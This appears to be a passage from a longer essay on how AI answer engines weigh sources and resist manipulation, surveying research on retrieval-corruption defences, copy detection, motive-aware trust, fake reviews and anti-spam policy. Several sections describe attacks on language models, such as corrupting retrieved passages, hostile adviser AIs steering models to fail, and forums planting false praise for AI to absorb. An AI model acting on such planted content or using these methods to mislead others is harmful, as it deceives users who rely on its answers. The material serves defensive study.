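Language models don't seem to weigh sources well on their own. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at judging whether a claim was true, but no better at taking account of its source. The models' ratings of sources had a correlation of 0.41 with the benchmark ratings, where 1 would be perfect, but the amount they revised their beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with those ratings. In a small experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to assess how trustworthy its documents were before rewriting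 an answer raised its score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Answering from each passage separately

An answer engine can also limit the influence of any single passage without knowing its source's record. Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved passages into one prompt, where a single bad one can determine the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it counts votes. For open questions, one version extracts keywords from each answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a reply from the rest.

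With this design, an attacker provably cannot change the winning answer if that answer's lead among the honest passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones, whatever the corrupted ones contain. For example, if an attacker controls one of ten passages and the other nine vote seven to two for an answer, the attacker can only make it seven to three. With one corrupted passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 71 per cent of the questions in a multiple-choice test. In an open-ended version they could guarantee 38 per cent, although the system answered 71 per cent correctly when nobody attacked it.

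The guarantee weakens as more passages are corrupted, and it disappears when five of the ten are. Xiang and colleagues think a small number is realistic, because an attacker is unlikely to control most of a search engine's top results. That seems fair for a stray joke such as the advice to put glue on pizza, their example of the problem, but less fair for a forum whose members fill several threads with the same praise.

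A single page is enough to defeat RobustRAG in a data void, where little else covers the subject. For short answers drawn from ten passages, RobustRAG keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers those passages yield. If all ten passages yield answers, a keyword must appear in two, but if five or fewer do, one appearance is enough. If only one passage mentions a hot-dog championship, RobustRAG keeps all the keywords in that passage's answer. On a subject that many pages cover, the threshold would remove an invented restaurant named on only one page, but also a real one that only one local mentioned.

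Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, improved on this by using the search engine's ranking. Their system also answers from each passage separately, then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. They prove that if at most a fifth of the passages are corrupted and the contradiction checker rarely errs, the chance that a corrupted passage survives shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

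ReliabilityRAG also loses less quality than RobustRAG when nobody is attacking. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten passages, another model scored them out of 100, giving ordinary RAG 81, ReliabilityRAG 80 and RobustRAG 61. After an attack through the lowest-ranked passage, ordinary RAG scored 10 and ReliabilityRAG 79.

This strength could become a weakness on questions of taste. Suppose that two of ten passages about the best steak in London praise Angus Steakhouse, and the other eight each honestly name a different restaurant. If the software treats rival claims to be the best as contradictions, the largest consistent set is the pair that praises Angus. Only a fifth of the passages are corrupt, which is within the theorem's limit. But the theorem also requires honest passages to agree, and diners often honestly disagree about which restaurant is best.

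### Five witnesses, or one

The votes in the weighted formula add up only if sources err independently, and this matters more than it may seem. Suppose five commenters are each right 80 per cent of the time, and all say that a café is open on Sundays. Starting from even odds, each one multiplies the odds by four:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024

If the five commenters reached their views independently, the odds that the café is open are 1,024 to 1. But if four of them copied the first, their comments add no evidence, and the odds are only 4 to 1. The chance that all five are wrong rises from about one in a thousand to one in five, although the thread looks the same.

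Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), showed how to detect copying from the answers alone. Two sources that give the same true answer may both simply be right. Two that give the same false answer are much more suspicious, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Let e be the probability that a source errs, n the number of possible false answers, and c the share of answers that a copier copies. The probability that two sources give the same false answer is

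- e² / n if they are independent
- e × c + (1 − c) × e² / n if one copies the other

The paper's main test on real data uses e = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, so these come to 0.0004 and 0.16. One shared error therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, and one shared true answer by only 1.2.

The software then reduces the votes of likely copiers. In one of the paper's examples, three sources agree, each pair has a 40 per cent chance of being dependent, and copiers copy 80 per cent of their answers. Together they count for about 2.1 votes instead of three. If each source were right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the odds that their shared answer is right would fall from 64 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The news page that repeated r/poisonai's story about the president is an obvious candidate for this reduction.

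Since nobody knows at the start which answers are false, the software estimates copying, accuracy and truth together in another loop. Dong and colleagues tested it on 877 online bookshops that often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. Taking the majority answer got 71 per cent of the author lists right, and weighting shops by accuracy alone got 79 per cent. Also allowing for copying raised this to 87 per cent, and recognising similar author lists brought it to 89 per cent.

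The paper also tested deliberate falsification in a simulation with 25 other sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers could not establish one false answer if they copied everything from their leader. But four were enough when the leader was accurate on every other question and the followers copied only 80 per cent of the leader's answers. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to establish five false answers. The method therefore protects well against sources that lie often, but poorly against accurate sources that lie about one thing, as in the r/london case.

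A group can also agree without any copying. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) studied 13 AI agents built on only five underlying models, so that many tended to make the same mistakes. Six of them, the largest group, used the same weak Llama model, and each answered fewer than half of 160 exam questions correctly. A simple majority vote of all 13 agents was right on 62 per cent of the questions. The Dawid and Skene method was right on only 50 per cent, because it treated the Llama agents' agreement as a sign of quality and ranked them as the most reliable. The same method beat a simple majority on simulated agents that erred independently, so its poor result here came from the shared errors.

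Looking for shared errors did not work when a group was large enough to decide which answers counted as true, because its mistakes then looked like correct answers and the software found no errors to compare. Berti-Equille had more success by counting all the agents built on one model as roughly one vote, which raised accuracy to about 72 per cent. An answer engine could do the same with forums, counting five r/london threads that praise Angus Steakhouse as one vote, so that a few restaurant guides could outvote them.

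But grouping also discards honest agreement. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the best agent, a simple majority rose to 81 per cent, while the grouped vote stayed at about 72. If fifty locals separately warn that a footpath floods, an engine that counts their warnings as one loses most of the value of their agreement. Berti-Equille tested two statistics for predicting, without an answer key, whether grouping would help or hurt, but across all four tests combined, neither did much better than chance.

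### A good record and one lie

These methods also have trouble when a usually honest community lies. Suppose r/london is right on 95 of 100 checkable questions about things like buses and opening hours, which gives its vote a weight of 2.94. A visitor now asks whether the steak sandwich at Angus Steakhouse is worth crossing the city for. Two restaurant guides, each right 80 per cent of the time, count as votes for no, with a combined weight of 2.77. The forum's false yes wins because its record on routine questions is so good. With a slightly worse record, it would have lost.

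The lie would probably never enter that record, since it is about a matter of taste. If it did, the forum would have 95 right answers out of 101, and its rating would fall only to 94 per cent.

Copy detection would not help much either, because members who share a motive can each write their own praise. They also disagree about many other things. With the settings Dong and colleagues used, each question that two sources answer differently lowers the odds of copying by a factor of five. Four ordinary disagreements about landlords or dentists would more than cancel the evidence from one shared falsehood, even if the software had already labeled it false.

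A shared motive can also reduce the value of agreement more than copying does. Suppose five people praise a sandwich. If four of them copied one honest diner who is right 80 per cent of the time, the odds that the sandwich is good are still 4 to 1, because one of them has tried it. If all five praise it to send tourists there, the odds stay even, because they would have written the same thing about a bad sandwich. To allow for this, an engine would have to consider whether the community is being honest or strategic on this subject, which its record on other subjects does not reveal.

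### A separate score for each subject

Supporters of weighting can reply that each source should be scored separately on each kind of question. *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a source's reliability can differ significantly between domains, and one of the methods it compares estimates expertise in each domain along with the answers. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system that keeps its trust scores strictly separate for each domain, because reputation systems are prone to attacks on identity. Under such a rule, a forum's good record on buses would not add weight to its restaurant recommendations.

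An engine might learn to read a biased source in reverse. If a forum reliably praised the restaurants its members disliked, its praise would be a useful warning. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts the single score in Reliability-Aware RAG with learning how a biased source's reports relate to the truth for each kind of question. But the engine needs correct answers to learn this from, and dividing them by kind of question leaves fewer for each.

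Reliability-Aware RAG used 200 questions to score its sources, and each source had documents on about 60 per cent of them, which gives roughly 120 marks per source. Divided among twenty subjects, that leaves six. A source that is right only 60 per cent of the time would get all six right about one time in twenty, and would then look perfect. To measure a reliability of about 80 per cent to within five points, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes

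1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

checked answers, for every source on every subject.

Statisticians often handle thin data by starting from the overall record and adjusting it as evidence arrives. But this brings back part of the original problem. If a forum's overall record of 95 per cent counts as much as 20 checks on restaurants, finding two lies about restaurants lowers its restaurant score only to 86 per cent.

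A few reliable checks can still help a lot. On Berti-Equille's exam questions, using 20 known answers to choose the best agent gave 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the grouped vote. An answer-engine company could perhaps pay people to eat at twenty London restaurants and compare their verdicts with each source's. That would expose a forum that misled outsiders about restaurants in general, but r/london may be honest about nearly all of them and mislead outsiders about only one chain. London has thousands of restaurants, so a random twenty would probably not include an Angus Steakhouse.

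## The case for weighing what a source stands to gain

Londoners gain when tourists go to an Angus Steakhouse instead of queueing at the Black Pig, and anyone can see this without eating at the steakhouse. A forum's record would probably not reveal a lie about a single chain, but its members' motive may be obvious from the start. An answer engine could therefore give less weight to claims that benefit the speaker if believed, and more weight to claims that go against the speaker's interest.

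People consider what an advertiser stands to gain when they read adverts. Suppose landlords call a flat quiet in 80 per cent of adverts for quiet flats and 70 per cent of adverts for noisy ones. The word "quiet" multiplies the odds that a flat is quiet by 80/70, or about 1.14, so a tenant learns almost nothing from it. Suppose landlords also admit to noise in 20 per cent of adverts for noisy flats and 1 per cent of adverts for quiet ones. An admission multiplies the odds that a flat is noisy by 20. The landlord's motive matters because it affects how often landlords would make each claim if it were false.

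### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Many restaurant tips on Reddit fit this description. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a listener can learn from such talk. In a simple version of the model, a restaurant's quality is a number between 0 and 1 that only the speaker knows. The listener wants to guess it exactly, while the speaker wants the guess to be too high by some amount b, the bias.

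If the listener believed exact figures, a speaker with a bias of 0.12 would describe a restaurant worth 0.50 as worth 0.62. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.12, the speaker would add more to compensate, and exact figures would soon mean nothing.

Vaguer statements can still be credible. With this bias, the speaker can use two descriptions, such as "poor" for anything below 0.26 and "decent" for anything above. The listener responds to each by guessing the middle of its range, 0.13 or 0.63. A speaker whose restaurant is worth 0.20 would like the listener to guess 0.32. Since 0.13 is closer to 0.32 than 0.63 is, the speaker does best by admitting that the place is poor.

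The number of descriptions that can survive, N, is the largest whole number for which

2b × N × (N − 1) < 1

In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), a bias of 0.01 allows seven descriptions, 0.04 allows four, 0.08 allows three and 0.12 allows two. From 0.25 upwards only one remains, so the listener learns nothing. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener likewise does no better than if the speaker had babbled, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

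A Londoner and a tourist who want the same table are close to that last case. But if the tourist asks about night buses, the Londoner has no reason to lie. The theory therefore gives an engine grounds to trust a forum on one subject and doubt it on another, without checking the hundreds of answers needed to score its reliability on each subject separately.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people often revealed more than the theory predicts a calculating speaker would. When the team gave the speaker's part to eight language models and told them their bias, the models mostly reported the true number plus the bias, which a listener who knows the bias can subtract. Forum members don't disclose their bias, however, and subtracting the same amount from every restaurant's score would still leave a decoy ranked above the restaurant it protects.

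### Praise from a forum that may be lying

Suppose an engine starts with a 30 per cent probability that a restaurant is good. An honest forum praises 80 per cent of good restaurants and 10 per cent of bad ones. A strategic forum wants to keep outsiders away from good places, so it praises only 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of bad ones. Let h be the probability that the forum is honest about restaurants. The chance that it praises a good restaurant is

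G = 0.8h + 0.1(1 − h)

and the chance that it praises a bad one is

B = 0.1h + 0.9(1 − h)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(good | praise) = 0.3G / (0.3G + 0.7B)

| Probability that the forum is honest | Probability that a praised restaurant is good |
|---|---|
| 100% | 77% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 53% | 30% |
| 0% | 5% |

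If the engine trusts the forum completely, praise raises the probability that the restaurant is good from 30 to 77 per cent. If the chance that the forum is honest (h) is 70 per cent, the chance of praise is 0.59 for a good restaurant (G) and 0.34 for a bad one (B), so praise raises the probability only to 43 per cent. When h is about 53 per cent, G and B are equal and praise changes nothing. Below that, praise counts against the restaurant.

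More praise can make it less likely that the restaurant is good. Suppose five members of the forum praise it, each judging it separately, and either all of them are honest or all are strategic. If the forum were certainly honest, the restaurant would almost certainly be good. If the forum has a 70 per cent chance of being honest, the probability that the restaurant is good is only 36 per cent, lower than after a single favourable comment. Praise is more common on a strategic forum because most restaurants are bad and a strategic forum praises nearly all of the bad ones. Each new compliment is therefore also evidence that the forum is strategic. A vote count would treat the five compliments as stronger support than one.

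These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on h. To use the formula, an engine would need to estimate h from signs of motive in what it reads.

### How well language models notice motives

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a blurred picture. Each model then saw another player's number and could revise its estimate. That number was either the player's advice or the player's real answer, which the model had "spied".

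Like people, both models moved their answers further towards the other player's answer when they had spied on it than when it was offered as advice. They also moved further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they moved more than 60 per cent of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved about a third of the way.

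The second experiment varied the motive more finely. Someone recommended a product or treatment in a short story about finance, property or medicine. The person was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover, and stood to earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 from the recommendation. The researchers assumed that a speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

λ × (listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's gain)

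Here λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for a selfless one. Each language model rated how much it trusted the person and how tempting the payment was. A Bayesian formula used those ratings to predict how much the recommendation should influence the model, and the team compared the prediction with the model's actual opinion of the product.

The leading models of the time did well, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Three models built for longer reasoning did worse. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received it, a gap that matters for answer engines.

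In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the deal benefited the channel. The correlations fell almost to zero. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped a little. The ranges below cover four ways of asking the questions.

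| Model | Short stories (average) | Real adverts | Real adverts with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |

The fall in correlation may overstate the weakness. Every channel had been paid, so motives varied less than in the stories, which usually lowers a correlation. The adverts also contained product information that a sensible reader might use. The test measured whether a model's opinion fitted its own ratings of trust and incentive, not whether the opinion was right about the product.

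Even with the reminder, the models did better on the shortest quarter of the adverts than on the longest quarter in most comparisons, which suggests that they account for motives less well in longer text. Forum threads are also long and messy, and unlike sponsored segments, they may never mention what the posters gain.

### Newer models and the price of suspicion

Those models are now old, but newer ones are also easy to mislead. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks. The models had to find a safe download among infected websites, choose the best online listing when one was a scam, or pick the right repair for faulty software. On their own, they solved about 70 per cent of the tasks. Advice from another AI with the hidden goal of making them fail lowered this by 41 percentage points on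 average, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

The models could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the hostile adviser's suggested actions −0.47 on average and the helpful adviser's 0.54. Robinson and colleagues concluded that the models were too trusting to make this assessment unprompted.

They built software that forces the step. It asks the model to pick an action without showing it the advice, and in a separate call asks it to rate the advised action without showing it the adviser's arguments. The software uses the rating to update λ, here its estimate of how helpful the adviser is. For example, if λ starts at 0.5 and the advised action gets a rating of −0.5, λ falls to 0.44. When the model's pick differs from the advised action, the software follows the advice only if λ is higher than an estimate of the model's own success rate.

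This raised success under hostile advice by 36 points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17. With a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative, the gain was 18 points and the loss was 16. The software would also be hard to apply to restaurants, because to rate the advised action, the model would have to know whether the steakhouse is any good, which is what the user wanted to find out.

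Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. Six models read workplace chats in which four sources gave conflicting figures. In one scenario, an analyst claimed to know a company's customer retention to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, which was impossible from 2,400 accounts. When the models saw that claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95 per cent of the time. But across all the chat scenarios, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74 per cent of the extra influence that sound ones did.

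Telling the models exactly what to check made some of them more sceptical, but it also reduced the influence of honest analysts. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst, measured on a scale where 1 means following the analyst completely, fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.18 when they were sound.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested which paragraphs persuaded earlier models, such as GPT-4, when they answered yes-or-no questions from supplied text. People could judge how convincing a single paragraph was, but the models could not put such a judgement into words. Models have since become much better at criticising a claim in isolation, but they still have difficulty using that criticism when several sources compete. They may also judge people's motives too favourably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026)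 reached that conclusion by comparing people's ratings of motives with those of Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models.

### Asking people what others will say

Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, developed a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

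Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 wrongly say yes. Those 65 expect 80 per cent of the group to say yes. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but also that the mistake is common, so they expect 70 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is 76.5 per cent yes and 23.5 per cent no. Since 35 per cent said no, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the method selects it over the majority's answer.

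Scraped threads rarely show what members expected the group to say. Upvotes show what people liked, or wanted others to see. A member who writes "I'll get downvoted for this" is making a rough prediction, but only people who expect to be in a minority write that way.

If an engine supplied the predictions itself from older posts, the method would endorse Angus Steakhouse. After decades of jokes about the restaurant, the engine would predict that hardly any Londoners would recommend it, so when thousands upvoted the recommendation, it would count as surprisingly popular. The method relies on people answering sincerely, and members who lie about a sandwich can also lie about what they expect others to say.

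### The r/codingbootcamp dispute

A speaker's interest can be hard to identify even when their job is public. According to Lofgren's *The Story of Codesmith*, Michael Novati is the most active moderator of r/codingbootcamp, a forum about short courses that train people to become programmers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, confirms that Novati is co-founder and chief technology officer of Formation, a company that helps software engineers prepare for job interviews.

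Lofgren calls Formation a competitor of the coding school Codesmith and accuses Novati of a long campaign against the school. Lofgren's team counted 425 negative posts and comments that Novati made about Codesmith over 487 days. When Lofgren asked ChatGPT whether Codesmith was a good bootcamp, the answer repeated criticism from the forum.

Codesmith's current and former chief executives told Lofgren that revenue had fallen by about 80 per cent from its peak, and blamed Reddit for half of the fall. They have an interest in that explanation, and Lofgren's article relies heavily on people from the school.

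*Full Archive*, a collection of Novati's Reddit posts, shows that Novati has openly told the forum about working on Formation's products. It also includes Novati's allegation that someone connected with Codesmith paid for fake accounts to get Novati banned. Neither that allegation nor Lofgren's view of Novati's motives has been independently confirmed.

A commenter quoted on a page hosted by the search company Kagi argued that Formation and the bootcamps serve different people. Bootcamp graduates may become Formation's customers later in their careers, so on this view Novati gains by giving them good advice now. The page is a weak source, but the argument is reasonable. If it is right, the same job gives Novati a reason to be honest.

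Lofgren also quotes founders of rival schools who praised Codesmith. Anthony Hughes of Tech Elevator "never minded losing to Codesmith", and Kush Patel of App Academy called it one of the best. Praise for a competitor goes against a founder's interest, so it would normally deserve extra weight. But Lofgren chose whom to quote, and the two founders may have had little to lose, since Hughes described the rivalry in the past tense and Patel was a former chief executive.

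An engine with all this information could tell its user about Novati's job and Codesmith's interest, then look for evidence that depends on neither. One candidate is a report by CIRR, a non-profit that collects results from bootcamps. The report found that 70 per cent of recent full-time Codesmith students had jobs in the field within a year, although forum posts have questioned CIRR's figures too. But a retrieved passage will seldom mention what its author or the forum's moderators do for a living.

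### Motives, prejudice and adaptation

Almost everyone who recommends something has a motive. A regular who praises a café may want it to stay in business, and may also want it to stay quiet. An engine can't dismiss everyone who cares about the outcome, because few others would bother to write. It has to estimate how much the motive would change what the person says. A fan's praise is useful evidence of a café's quality only if the fan would stop recommending it when the food got worse.

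A speaker's motive does not make a claim false. If the speaker would make the same claim whether or not it were true, the engine should return to what it believed before. It should believe the opposite only if it has good reason to think the speaker makes the claim more often when it is false. The engine should discount only the part of a claim that rests on the speaker's word. A menu with prices is useful evidence even when the restaurant's owner posted it.

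A greater danger is that suspicion turns into prejudice against a whole community. Suppose a forum is honest, but an engine puts the chance of that at only 50 per cent. In the restaurant example, the forum's sincere praise for a good restaurant would then lower the engine's estimate that the restaurant is good from 30 to 28 per cent. A language model with a vague bias against some group could make the same mistake with immigrants discussing their own cuisine or patients discussing their illness. It would help if engines discounted a community's claims only when its members had an interest in the particular question and showed some sign of acting on it. On r/london, the complaint about crowds and the open hope of misleading AI would meet that standard.

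If engines give extra weight to claims against interest, members can also adapt by pretending to be reluctant, and an anonymous account loses nothing by doing so. The mock-solemn notice on r/london did this as a joke, presenting the praise as something Londoners would rather not share.

Treating a forum's recommendations as warnings would be even easier to exploit, because Londoners could keep tourists away from the Black Pig by praising it. Ignoring the forum's recommendations would prevent this, but tourists would also lose the honest ones.

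## The case for stopping manipulation before it is retrieved

An answer engine would not have to judge r/london's honesty if the false praise of Angus Steakhouse had disappeared before the engine searched for it. Search companies, platforms and regulators mostly remove deceptive text where people publish it, or make publishing it risky enough that few people try.

Stopping manipulation before it is retrieved has advantages over judging passages one at a time. An engine has only a few lines of text to judge, but Reddit can also check how old the author's account is, how it votes and which other accounts behave like it. Removing a post protects the people who read the thread as well as the users of every engine that would have retrieved it. A regulator can also punish the company that paid for a post, even if the post got past every filter. Search engines and review sites have fought deceit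 in these ways for more than twenty years.

### Google bombs and TrustRank

Google's early search results depended heavily on PageRank, a formula that treats a link to a page as a vote for it and gives more weight to votes from pages that have many votes themselves. The score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(q) / L(q)

where the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, N is the number of pages on the web, and d is usually 0.85. Each page therefore divides most of its score among the pages it links to. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, Google's founders, explained in 1998 that Google also credited the words of a link to the page at the other end, because other people often describe a page better than its own text does.

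In late 2003 bloggers used this to play a joke on George W. Bush. They linked the words "miserable failure" to his official biography, and Google soon listed the biography first for that phrase. This was a Google bomb, a campaign of links that makes a page rank for words the campaigners choose. As few as 32 pages linked to the biography with those words, according to a Newsday count reported by the BBC. So few were enough because the White House site already had a high score and hardly anyone else was competing for the phrase.

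Google left the joke alone for three years, partly because it was reluctant to change results by hand. In January 2007 it introduced an algorithm that detected such campaigns from their link structure and reduced their effect. A search for the phrase then mostly returned articles about the prank. Google's engineers said they had given Google bombs a low priority because the phrases were obscure, but that people had begun to take the results for Google's own opinion. Users could make that mistake even more easily with an AI answer, because it repeats the claim in the engine's own words.

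Google had to keep rerunning the fix. Matt Cutts, who then led Google's work on web spam, wrote in 2009 that the detector had to process the entire index, so Google ran it only a handful of times a year. When the White House redirected Bush's old page to Barack Obama's that January, Obama's page briefly ranked high in searches for "failure".

The Google bombers are the closest precedent for r/london because they were amateurs playing a joke, with nothing to sell. Google stopped them by no longer counting their links, without identifying or punishing anyone. But their campaign was unusually easy to spot because the phrase in the links had nothing to do with the text of the biography, whereas praise for the steak at a steakhouse looks ordinary.

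In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed another approach, which starts from sites that somebody has checked and assumes that good sites seldom link to spam. From an index of about 31 million sites, software picked out those from which links led to much of the rest of the web. The team inspected 1,250 of these by hand and kept 178 that clearly belonged to a government, a university, a company or some other accountable body.

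Trust then spreads from these seeds through links by the PageRank formula, except that the fixed share (1 − d) goes only to the seeds instead of every page. Suppose a seed has a trust of 1 and links to five sites. Each receives 0.85 × 1/5 = 0.17. If one of those sites links to two more, each of the two receives 0.85 × 0.17/2, or about 0.07. A spam site that no trusted site links to receives nothing, however many links its owner creates from other spam sites. When the team checked a sample by hand, the sites with the highest trust included very little spam, while PageRank had placed some spam near the top.

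Gyöngyi and colleagues knew that message boards were a weak point, because a spammer could post a link on a good board that nobody moderated. With answer engines, the spammer doesn't need the link because the comment itself is the content, and it sits on a site that would be highly trusted because of other people's work. According to its published spam policies, Google still generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain.

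### Who posts fake reviews

Reviews resemble forum advice more closely than links do, and economists have measured when people fake them. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared 2,931 American hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on Tripadvisor in a few minutes, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked through it, so posting a fake review there required paying for a room.

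A dirty bathroom should lower a hotel's rating on both Tripadvisor and Expedia, but the sites attract different travellers, so a gap between a hotel's two ratings is weak evidence of faking. The team therefore asked whether the gap was wider for hotels with more reason to cheat. Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent hotel gets five stars in 38 per cent of its Tripadvisor reviews and 30 per cent of its Expedia reviews, while a chain hotel gets 33 and 31 per cent. The independent hotel's gap is eight points and the chain's is two, and the extra six points are a sign of faking.

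Mayzlin and colleagues expected owners of a single independent hotel to post the most fake reviews, because a large company has more to lose if it is caught. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner and a small management company had about seven more fake positive reviews on Tripadvisor than a hotel with the weakest incentives to fake them. The average hotel had about 120 reviews. A hotel next door to a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated one. Ownership and distance are public, so a platform could have used them to predict where fake reviews would be common without reading any reviews, though not to identify which ones were fake.

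Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas found that the temptation also changes over time. *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016) covers more than 316,000 Yelp reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp's software had filtered out about 16 per cent of them as suspicious, and Luca and Zervas used these as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants tended to receive suspicious positive reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, whose customers already know what to expect, received fewer. Suspicious negative reviews became more common when a restaurant faced more competition.

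The filter surely caught some honest reviews and missed some false ones. Luca and Zervas therefore also studied businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern.

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio monitored private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, so they could watch reviews being bought and did not need a filter. They then tracked about 1,500 of the advertised products on Amazon. A reviewer typically bought the product, left five stars and received a refund from the seller. Amazon therefore had a record of a real purchase from a real account, so a rule like Expedia's would have let the review through.

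Some of the products whose sellers bought reviews already had many reviews and high ratings, so a weak reputation is of limited use in predicting cheating. Ratings rose while sellers were buying reviews, but only for a short time. After sellers stopped, the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products, which suggests that most of these sellers had been selling poor goods. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already made the sales.

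### Making fakes expensive

Regulators try to change this calculation. Since October 2024, a rule of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has specifically prohibited businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. The ban includes reviews written by AI. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Courts could impose a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each knowing violation in 2025.

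A seller who thinks only about money will stop faking when

q × F > G

where q is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, and G is the profit from the fake. If one fake review brings in $500, a penalty of $53,088 deters the seller as long as the chance of having to pay it is above about 0.9 per cent. This looks easy to achieve, but q has probably been very low. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations, a small number beside the 1,500 products that He and colleagues found on one site.

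A company can also end up paying less than the judgment against it. In 2019, before the rule, the FTC sued Cure Encapsulations, which had paid a website to post Amazon reviews of its weight-loss supplement. The settlement set a judgment of $12.8 million but suspended it on payment of $50,000 and some unpaid taxes.

European Union rules in force since May 2022 forbid traders to post or commission false reviews, or to claim that reviews come from real customers without taking reasonable steps to check. Britain adopted a similar ban in April 2025 and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fakes. Its Competition and Markets Authority can fine an offender up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover without going to court. The threat of such fines puts pressure on platforms, which are much easier to find than anonymous reviewers.

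Some forum posts fall within these laws. The American rule covers reviews and also testimonials, which are promotional messages that readers are likely to take for a customer's real experience. A comment by a supplement company posing as a happy customer seems to fit that description. A Londoner's insincere praise of somebody else's restaurant does not, because the Londoner is neither a business nor promoting one for gain.

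### Google's rule for AI answers

In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to AI answers, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* compares the old and new definitions of spam. The old one covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly, and the new one adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google enforces the policies with software and sometimes human reviewers, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

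A spam update followed in June. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech study, whose insertions were short and in ordinary prose, as evidence that the policy is difficult to enforce at the source. Google's list of spam techniques includes hidden text, repeated keywords and forum comments stuffed with links, such as one that signs off with "best pizza san diego", but a plain sentence recommending a pizzeria has none of these features.

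Read literally, the new definition would cover the Londoners who hoped that AI would learn from their thread. But Google's penalties apply to pages and sites, not to the people who comment on them. Google would have to recognise the joke before it could demote the thread, and demoting Reddit as a whole would punish millions of honest contributors. Google's separate policy against publishing on a respected site mainly to exploit its ranking seems to describe a planted Reddit comment, but Google lists forums and comment sections as examples of what the policy does not prohibit, since forums exist to publish other people's writing.

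Google's rules apply only to Google Search, so an answer engine that uses a different index may still retrieve a page that Google has demoted.

### Reddit's figures

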